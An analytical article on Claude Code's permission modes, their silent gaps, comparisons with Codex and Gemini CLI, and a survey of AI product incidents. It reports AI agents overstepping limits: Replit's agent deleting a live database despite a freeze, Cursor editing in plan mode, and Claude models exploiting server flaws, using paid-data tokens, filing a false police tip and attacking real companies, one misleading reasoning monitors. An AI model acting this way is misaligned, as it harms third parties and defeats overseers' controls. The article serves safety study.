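The background classifier in auto mode doesn't check every action. According to Anthropic on 24 November 2026, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then automatically approves reads and edits inside the working directory, except for some protected files, and sends most other actions to the classifier. Most changes to a project's code therefore go ahead without review. By default, the classifier is meant to block actions such as deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and "toggling, ramping, or deleting a production feature flag".

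Even in bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code still applies deny rules, asks before any action the user has listed as needing approval, and by default asks before deleting a critical directory such as the user's home folder. It recognizes these deletions by examining the command, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some.

Deny rules come closest to holding in every mode, but a mod (an extension the user has installed) can still approve some calls that they match. Anthropic's November documentation says that deny rules "block in every mode" and gives this exception in a part about deletion commands. Mods also weaken dontAsk. According to Anthropic's changelog, tool calls that a mod makes itself have raised no prompt since 9 November 2026, even in that mode, although deny rules do apply to them. A user who installs a mod may not realize that it changes what a mode enforces.

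### How a session gets its starting mode

For a new terminal session, Claude Code looks for a mode in three places and uses the first it finds:

1. An option on the command line, such as `--permission-mode plan`.
2. The `defaultMode` value in a settings file. An organization's or project's value outranks the user's own.
3. A built-in default.

If the result is auto mode but it isn't available, the session starts in Manual. An administrator may have turned auto mode off, the chosen model may not support it, or Anthropic may have temporarily disabled it on its servers. The same command on the same computer can therefore start a session in a different mode from one day to the next.

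The built-in default changed during the autumn. The September column below comes from Anthropic's documentation of 23 September, and the later versions from its documentation of 24 November:

| Session in which nobody has chosen a mode | 23 September 2026 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal or VS Code, on a Pro, Max or Team plan | Auto | Auto |
| Terminal or VS Code, on an Enterprise plan or with an API key | Manual | Auto from 2.1.283 |
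| Terminal or VS Code, through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock | Manual | Auto from 2.1.283 |
| Non-interactive run or Agent SDK | Manual | Manual from 2.1.302 |

Enterprise users with no saved starting mode who upgraded Claude Code past version 2.1.283 went from approving most edits to approving almost none, without changing a setting. Claude Code announces the change with a notice the first time the built-in default starts a session in auto mode, but in the terminal the notice appears only once. Users who had saved a starting mode in their own settings kept it, so saving the current mode is a useful precaution even when it is already the default.

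Users of Amazon Bedrock and similar services had to set a variable to make auto mode available in versions 2.1.158 to 2.1.206. Version 2.1.207 removed that requirement, and from version 2.1.283 interactive sessions started in auto mode by default. Sessions still start in Manual for organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

The starting mode has also depended on feature flags. In September, an interactive session that could not fetch its flags started in Manual, whatever the user's plan. The first session after an installation could also start in Manual because the flags might not arrive in time, and the next session could then start in auto mode. By November, Anthropic said that the built-in default depends only on how the user runs Claude Code, and that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every provider. Sessions on cloud providers normally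 don't fetch flags, so missing flags evidently no longer make interactive sessions there start in Manual. In non-interactive runs, however, missing flags could lead to auto mode until version 2.1.302.

### One user, several interfaces

Suppose a team wants everyone to plan before editing, and puts `plan` in its project's settings file. A developer on a Pro plan, who has never chosen a mode, opens the project. Under the rules that Anthropic published in September, the result depends on which interface the developer uses:

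| Interface | Starting mode |
|---|---|
| Terminal | Plan |
| JetBrains plugin | Plan, because it runs Claude Code in a terminal |
| Desktop app | Plan |
| VS Code extension | Auto |

The VS Code extension never takes the starting mode from a project's settings. It first checks its own setting, then the mode the user last picked in the extension, if that was Manual, acceptEdits or auto. On some plans, it then checks the organization's and the user's settings files. If none of these sets a mode, it uses the built-in default. The team's file would be correct and work for most of the team, but this developer's agent could edit files from the first message. The developer might notice, because the extension shows "Auto" below the conversation.

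As of September, the VS Code extension on an Enterprise plan did not read any settings file when choosing a starting mode, including the one the organization manages. An administrator who set plan mode in that file would have controlled the starting mode for terminal sessions but not for conversations in VS Code. Turning auto mode off for the organization worked in both places.

The desktop app remembers the mode a user picks for each folder, except plan mode, which lasts for only one session. The user's choice takes priority over the settings files. A developer who once chose a looser mode to finish a job could return to that folder weeks later and still be in that mode.

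Sessions on Anthropic's servers ignore `dontAsk` in a settings file without showing a message and start in whatever mode the dropdown menu shows, so a team that relies on `dontAsk` to lock down a project loses that restriction. They also ignore `bypassPermissions`, so a project can't start a session with its checks off. In these sessions, `default` lets Claude edit files without asking. The menu accurately labels it "Accept edits", but the same value gives the agent less freedom on the user's own computer.

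### More than 200 variables

Besides permission modes and settings files, the configuration includes environment variables, which are values that a program reads from the system that starts it. Anthropic's reference page listed more than 200 of them on 23 November. Most control things like timeouts and screen display and have little to do with safety.

At least six variables change how Claude Code handles dangerous deletion commands. One of them, CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS, requires version 2.1.311 or later and removes the prompt that bypassPermissions otherwise keeps for deleting critical directories. Claude Code prints a line at startup about whether this variable is working. If each of the six variables is either on or off, they combine with the six permission modes in 2^6 × 6 = 384 ways, though many of those combinations must behave alike.

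The variables don't all follow the same rules. DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0 turns telemetry off, but DO_NOT_TRACK=0 leaves it on. Claude Code ignores some variables if they come from a settings file, and accepts others from the user's file but not the project's. It also accepts a few old variables that no longer do anything. One is CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_AUTO_MODE, which cloud-provider users once needed. An administrator who finds it in an old script could wrongly conclude that it controls whether auto mode is available.

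A session's starting mode can also depend on whether the session fetches its feature flags. In September, Anthropic listed 13 features or behaviors that a session could lose without the fetch, including the starting mode, remote control and the tool for importing settings. Four variables could stop the fetch, three of them as a side effect of limiting telemetry or other network traffic. On 6 November, Anthropic added CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS, which also stops the fetch but doesn't turn off telemetry.

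### When plan mode does not block edits

Plan mode's exception for users who could switch to bypassPermissions applies to more people than it may seem to. The `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` option, for example, only adds bypassPermissions to the modes a user can select later. A cautious user might start with that option, choose plan mode and never select bypassPermissions. That user still loses plan mode's blocks, and according to Anthropic this applies to commands as well as edits:

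| During planning | Bypass not available | Bypass available in an interactive terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Do not edit | Do not edit |
| File edits | Blocked until the user approves the plan | Run without a prompt |
| Commands that could change files | The classifier or the user must approve them | Run without a prompt, with a few exceptions |
| Status bar | plan mode on | plan mode on |

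The exceptions in the right-hand column resemble those in bypassPermissions itself. Claude Code still asks about actions the user has listed and about critical deletions. In September, Anthropic described the exception as applying to any session with bypass available, but by 24 November it had limited it to interactive terminal sessions.

Anthropic does not explain the exception, but convenience may be one reason. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, a blog post from December 2025, says that early versions of plan mode did not inherit the user's permissions and kept asking for approval. Its author, who normally ran Claude Code with every permission granted, hardly used the mode because the requests were so annoying.

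The author examined plan mode and found no enforcement beyond repeated reminders to the model. This seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that Claude Code blocks edits. Both accounts could be true if the author was looking at a session with bypass available or a version with weaker enforcement, but it isn't clear from the post which applies. The author also notes that Claude writes its plan with the ordinary file-editing tool. Claude Code therefore can't enforce plan mode by removing that tool, and has to distinguish the plan from every other file.

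Leaving plan mode is also easy to get wrong. In September, Anthropic told users to press Shift+Tab to leave without approving the plan. According to the November documentation, this works only when no approval prompt is open. If one is open, Shift+Tab approves the plan, and a user who wants to leave has to press Esc first. A user trying to leave could therefore tell the agent to start editing. This is a mode error in Sarter and Woods's sense, because the same key does different things in different states.

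When a user approves a plan, the option they choose also sets the next mode. The first option normally switches to auto mode, but in a session that started with bypass permissions enabled, it switches to bypassPermissions. The option's text shows this in capital letters, but a user who is thinking only about whether the plan is good might miss it.

### When the label or the mode is wrong

Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets someone follow and direct a session on their own computer from a phone or web browser. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.202, sessions connected with the `/remote-control` command or the matching startup option did not report their permission mode, so the phone could show Manual while the computer was in acceptEdits. The label was wrong, but approval requests still followed the real mode.

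One such mismatch remained in September 2026. A session never reports bypassPermissions to the phone or browser, so if someone switches to that mode at the computer, the remote label doesn't change. A person watching a session marked "Manual" would stop receiving approval requests and might conclude that the agent was not trying to do anything that needed approval.

Until version 2.1.246, a session could lose its permission mode when a user closed and resumed it. Ishikawa reports that sessions that had ended in plan mode resumed in a different mode in the VS Code extension, and in some non-interactive runs, if the user had not set a permission mode. Ishikawa lists the fix under security. Depending on which mode replaced plan mode, a user who stopped halfway through a plan could have returned to an agent that was free to start making the changes. It isn't known how many people this affected,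 or whether any lost work because of it.

### Limits that exist only in the conversation

Users can also set limits by typing them, as in "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying". Anthropic says that in auto mode the classifier blocks actions that would break such a limit, even if its standard rules would allow them, until the user lifts the limit in a later message. Claude cannot lift the limit by deciding that its condition has been met.

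But Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule. The classifier finds it by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action. When a conversation grows long, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary (compaction). If this removes the message that contained the limit, the classifier may no longer find it. The mode and status bar stay the same, and the user remembers giving the instruction, so the limit can be lost without the user noticing.

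Users may not know when compaction happens. It normally starts as the conversation approaches a size limit, and a variable can lower that limit. Anthropic notes that since 30 October 2026, Claude Code has also summarized very long conversations in VS Code and the desktop app while they sit idle, and that it may use the summary when the user next writes. A developer could type a restriction, take a lunch break and return to a conversation that no longer contains it.

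The summary may well preserve the limit, and Anthropic says only that a limit "can be lost". For a hard guarantee, it recommends a deny rule. Since version 2.1.105 in April 2026, users can also add a hook that blocks compaction, but this doesn't make more room for a long conversation.

Permission rules have also failed. On 15 April 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault that let a hook switch a session to bypassPermissions even though an administrator had disabled that mode. Two days later, it extended deny rules to commands that run inside certain other commands, such as `sudo`, and stopped some commands from leaving the sandbox without a permission prompt. That same month, researchers reported that public builds could fail to enforce deny rules, although the same code contained a stricter, unreleased checker, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long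 workflows* (2026) and Cyber Security News. Anthropic has reportedly fixed this fault.

A deny rule is still better than an instruction in the conversation. An administrator can read the rule, and compaction does not remove it. If the rule has a gap, Anthropic can fix the code for everyone.

### How do Codex and Gemini CLI compare?

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of permissions in Codex. The sandbox mode sets what commands can reach, and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask for approval. Each has three common values. The sandbox can be read-only, allow writing in the project, or impose no restrictions. Codex can ask before running any command it doesn't already trust, ask only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never ask.

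Keeping the layers separate helps with planning. OpenAI tells users who want to plan without making changes to switch to read-only mode, in which the operating system enforces the limit on commands. If the user also turns off approval prompts, Codex can still only read and cannot request more access. OpenAI's *权限*, its Chinese-language permissions page, says that letting a model review requests in place of the user does not widen the sandbox either. In Claude Code, by contrast, having bypassPermissions available can remove plan mode's blocks.

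However, Codex has an option that removes both layers at once, and its sandbox may not work inside some containers. Claude Code also has a sandbox that users can add to any mode, so the two products differ partly in what their planning modes include.

The products also use similar words for different arrangements. The table compares who decides about two actions in some of their modes, including two of Gemini CLI's:

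| Agent and mode | Editing an ordinary project file | Running a command that needs the network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | User | User |
| Claude Code, auto | No review | Classifier |
| Codex, "Auto" preset | No review | User |
| Codex, auto-review | No review | Reviewer model |
| Gemini CLI, DEFAULT | User | User |
| Gemini CLI, AUTO_EDIT | No review | User |

"Auto" in Codex therefore leaves the riskier decisions to a person, while "auto" in Claude Code leaves them to a model. Someone who switches from Codex to Claude Code and picks the familiar name will no longer see most of the approval requests they are used to. OpenAI's desktop app has a mode much like Codex's "Auto" preset but calls it "Ask for approval", even though it doesn't ask before editing files in the project. OpenAI's *Permissions* uses a third set of names, in which `:workspace` lets Codex write inside the project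 and to temporary folders.

Codex's starting mode varies as well. OpenAI says Codex recommends the Auto preset in version-controlled folders, where users can usually undo changes, and read-only mode in other folders. It may also start in read-only mode until the user marks a folder as trusted. One setting can also affect another. Choosing full access switches web search from stored results to live pages, which are more likely to contain hostile instructions. If a user turns on network access without the feature that restricts traffic to approved addresses, commands can contact any address. That feature has no effect when network access is off.

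Claude Code looks worse than its rivals in this comparison partly because Anthropic publishes more about its faults. The remote label and the lost plan mode are known because Anthropic announced the fixes or noted the version in which the behavior changed. OpenAI's pages on Codex's modes mostly explain how they work now, so readers can't tell from them how many mismatches Codex has had. Outsiders can check some of this because the code of both Codex and Gemini CLI is public, but they would have to find the faults themselves, while Anthropic has already listed faults in Claude Code.

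A product can also avoid a mismatch by not offering the restriction. According to *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, in December 2025 the coding agent pi had no plan mode, and another, Amp, was removing its own. Without a plan mode, users can't be wrong about whether it is on, but they have to use another control or rely on the model to follow instructions to keep the agent from editing while it plans.

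## Which failures of AI products fit this pattern?

Most of the known faults in Claude Code's modes are documented in short release notes, which rarely mention what happened to users. Companies have publicly explained some other AI product failures in more detail. A failure resembles Knight Capital's if a setting, mode or code path kept a restriction from applying to some action, and the people relying on that restriction got no warning.

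Many well-known incidents don't fit this pattern. In some, nobody had built the restriction into the software, and in others the model detected a limit and bypassed it. Fixing a skipped check would not have helped in either case.

### Old code and missed folders

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without prompting, and xAI suspended its replies that evening. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds into Grok, and the update accidentally added retired instructions to the model's input. The update was live for 16 hours.

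xAI says its staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behavior. The lines they identified do not mention Jews or Hitler. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to match the tone of a thread at the expense of its "core values", so it echoed extremist posts. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new standing instructions.

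As at Knight, a change elsewhere reactivated something the company had retired but left in the code. But xAI describes a conflict between instructions and values, not a filter that failed to run. The failure was also public from the start.

Old code may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had deliberately told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". One of the retired lines similarly told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The timing supports xAI's explanation, because the worst posts came within a day of the update and several days after the deliberate change. Still, the two instructions may have reinforced each other, and xAI has an obvious reason to emphasize the accidental one.

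Microsoft's case is closer to the pattern. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using a person's emails and documents. A company can label items "Confidential" and write a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026 Copilot Chat was summarizing some labelled emails anyway. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* explains that these policies did not apply in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts.

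*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* reports that customers first raised the problem on 21 January and that Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory of 3 February. The fault therefore lasted at least 13 days, and probably longer, since customers may not have noticed it at once. Microsoft fixed it with a configuration update, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. A setting may have determined which folders the rule covered, or Microsoft may have used a setting to turn off the faulty code.

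An administrator could have checked the policy and the label on an email, tested Copilot on a labelled message in the inbox, and found that everything worked. Only a test of the other two folders would have revealed the fault. The fault also weakened the protection of the inbox. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent mail presumably contains whole threads, including the incoming messages. Copilot could therefore have read a protected message in the user's reply to it.

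### A bug that Anthropic's staff could not reproduce

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. These changes reduced quality rather than safety, and none involved a permission check, but one shows how a company's own experiments can hide a fault from the people looking for it.

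Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see on later turns why it made its earlier choices. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. By then the server would no longer have a temporary copy of the conversation, so deleting the reasoning would make the session cheaper to resume.

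A bug made the program delete old reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why" it was doing what it did. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the problem because the company was running an experiment on message queues that affected only them, and because a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions. Staff therefore missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use inside the company. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

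Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. This should help with faults that an internal experiment hides, but the display change hid this bug in public builds too. To find it reliably, testers needed a session that had been idle for an hour, with the display change turned off. Automated review may also help. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty change and the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

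In another of the three changes, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It explained the change inside the product and, after complaints, added startup notices and a visible selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. The episode suggests that most people keep a vendor's default even when the vendor tells them about it. It doesn't prove that users missed the notices, because some may have been content with medium.

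The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic had found no problem in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it find the causes. A missing safety check would probably have produced far fewer reports.

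### Restrictions that were only instructions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent not to make any more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database. Lemkin posted about it on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that this should never have been possible.

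The freeze was a message in a conversation, and Replit's software had no setting for it. The software had therefore never enforced the restriction, rather than enforcing it and then stopping. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from those used by live applications. With that separation, an agent working in development can't delete live data, however it interprets the user's instructions. He also promised a mode for planning without risk to the code.

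A planning mode gives that protection only if the program blocks edits. In the code editor Cursor's plan mode, the agent should not change files until the user approves the plan and presses "Build". In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, a user running a version built on 15 December 2025 reported that the agent often changed files anyway, especially with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. In one case it had essentially carried out the plan before the user could read it. A member of Cursor's staff called this a serious issue and "a bug on our side with model-specific behavior", and suggested switching to Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5.

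Changing the model did not permanently solve the problem. A few months later, in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, Carlos_Pineiro reported the same behavior with Claude 4.6 Opus in a version of Cursor built on 12 March 2026. Cursor's staff said it was a known issue and advised starting a new chat, because the mode was "more reliable at the start of a new session", and using phrases such as "update the plan". They later announced a fix. If both reports concern the same fault, it lasted about three months.

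This advice would make little difference if the program were blocking every edit, because a block would stop edits from any model, regardless of the conversation's length or the user's wording. So for at least some edits, plan mode must have depended on the model to follow instructions. Cursor may have relied on instructions for every edit, or it may have had a block that missed one way of editing. Either explanation fits the difference between models, since some models attempt forbidden edits more often and some may use different editing tools.

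Cursor's users had more reason than Lemkin to expect enforcement, because they had selected a named mode in the product. The failure was also easy to see, since a user waiting for a plan will probably notice several changed files, and Cursor has an "Undo All" button.

### Can an agent mistake its own situation?

In these cases, people were wrong about what the software would allow. An agent can also misjudge its situation and, for example, treat a live system as a test. This resembles mode confusion if the agent would have acted differently had it judged correctly. An agent that recognizes a limit and works around it isn't confused about its mode.

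Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, mostly describes workarounds. Its four categories are running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic considers most of the behaviors forms of "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task.

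Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) includes examples that do not fit this pattern. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to get data that the agency charges for. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool, so it exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server to run commands there. The models were working around a fee and a blocked route, and no restriction had silently stopped applying.

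The false tip in the article's title is harder to classify. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as assigned. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later.

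Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, Claude may have treated a real police form as part of an exercise. But Anthropic had sent Claude to real websites with instructions not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms in general, and this incomplete list of prohibitions was the main fault. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

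The best evidence about mistaken agents comes from a different set of incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Four Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

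These incidents fit the pattern whatever the models believed. The restriction was isolation from the internet, and it was off while the staff assumed it was on and the written instructions reflected that assumption. As is usual in such exercises, the models were also running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products. One control was off while people relied on another, as with Volvo's braking system in the Uber car. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

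The gap went undetected for months. Anthropic disclosed three of the four incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the earliest, from January 2026, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

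In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because the explanation relied on the models' stated beliefs. By then, its researchers had run resampling experiments, in which they restarted a model partway through the incident, changed the evidence in front of it and observed whether it acted differently. If a false belief was causing the attack, correcting that belief should stop it.

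The results differed between the three models that Anthropic studied in depth:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake was about permission, and it seems to have mattered.
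- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. When it realized its error, it stopped. But when researchers reran it from parts of the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck.
- **Claude Mythos 5** repeatedly described its environment as a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

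Mode confusion therefore explains Opus 4.7's behavior reasonably well but Mythos 5's poorly. Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognize a real system when they saw the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. This comparison also avoids some of the circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel criticized, because the researchers changed the evidence and measured the effect.

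A model's false account of its situation can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. Claude Code's auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents.

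It is still unclear how often models mistake real work for a test. The scan of 481 million transcripts can't provide a rate, because it searched for serious intrusions and its first stage flagged only about 2% of the transcripts for closer review, mainly for signs of internet access. It would not have counted a model that treated a real website as an exercise and did nothing harmful.

The published figures on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, come from audits, where the model is right. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. The rate that matters here is how often a model mistakes real work for a test.

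Cheema also objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, and by how much. The effect could depend on the task, since a model may act more carefully when it detects signs of an honesty audit and with less restraint when it detects signs of a hacking exercise. In Anthropic's later reconstructions of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were correct, the reconstructions can't show what the models would do on the real internet.

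### Comparing the cases

These cases can't show how common the pattern is, because each was discovered through a visible effect or a deliberate search. A restriction that failed without either would be missing from the list.

| Case | What should have prevented the harm | Why it did not | How long | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, early 2026 | Administrators' rule on confidential items | The rule did not apply in two mail folders | At least 13 days | Yes |
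| Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, 2026 | Isolation from the internet | A misconfiguration left access open | Months from the first incident to its discovery | Yes |
| Cursor's plan mode, 2025–26 | A mode that should prevent edits | Some edits depended on the model's cooperation | About three months, if it was one fault | In part: code may never have blocked those edits |
| Grok, July 2025 | The model's values and instructions | An update brought back retired instructions | 16 hours | In part: old code returned, but no known check was skipped |
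| Claude Code's lost reasoning, spring 2026 | Reviews and tests | An experiment and a display change hid the bug | 15 days | In part: the fault was hidden, but it affected quality |
| Replit, July 2025 | A code freeze typed by the user | The software did not enforce it | From the start | No: there was no enforced restriction to lose |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Written prohibitions | They did not cover ordinary forms | 72 days until discovery | No: the instructions were incomplete |
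| Claude's workarounds, reported October 2026 | Fees, tokens and limits on tools | The models found other routes | Varied | No: the models worked around the limits |

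## Does human approval make up for a wrong mode?

Human approval, a common answer to failures like these, can help only if a prompt still appears and the person reading it says no. But Claude Code runs edits without a prompt when its plan mode has lost its blocks, and Copilot summarized confidential emails without asking anyone.

### What 1,053 testers did

Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous requests before it made auto mode the default on several plans. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had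 changed.

Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
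| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human and the classifier for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the human raises the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points, while adding the classifier to the human raises it by 76 points.

The testers did worst on the commands the classifier missed, probably because some commands look harmless to both people and models. They refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it let through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116.

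Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show it. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

### Would real users do better?

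Anthropic sells auto mode and was about to turn it on for most of its subscribers, so it had an interest in the result. With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% has a sampling error of only about two points either way. The set-up is a bigger worry, because testers weren't working on their own projects and lost nothing if a command destroyed the files. Some may have approved commands they would have refused at work, although knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful.

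The testers were doing assigned tasks, so they also lacked a real user's main advantage, which is knowing what they meant. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examined dangerous actions that the classifier had missed. In most of them, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who types "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) knows whether that includes overwriting the branch's history, while a tester has less information to judge by. The 6 extra catches therefore probably understate what an attentive owner of the code would add.

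People can review actions much better when that is their only task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke the user's stated rules. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt. They still approved 24.2% when the prompt also showed the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action. The fuller prompt also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33, and at that pace 100 prompts would take 55 minutes.

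Neither experiment tested people who were wrong about the mode. Someone who believes another safeguard is on has less reason to read the prompt, much as the Asiana pilots had less reason to watch their airspeed. The refusal rate among such people could therefore be even lower.

### Why do people reject plans but approve prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures; the rate in the earlier post was 93%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer model for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it reviews, which OpenAI counts as good performance.

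By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan usually comes before the work starts, in ordinary language, when the user has to decide what happens next anyway. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way and often shows a command whose effects the user can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. It traces 105 of 290 reports of harm partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

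The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch danger, though, because Claude Code's option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", and many users who choose it probably just want a different approach. In a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People seem to pay attention to whether the agent is doing the job they wanted. Even careful reading of a plan also can't catch a command that isn't in it.

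Developers in that survey who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, against 67% of the rest, a gap that could be chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported.

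Many users avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python program. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff, including one that always let Codex start another copy of itself with its checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

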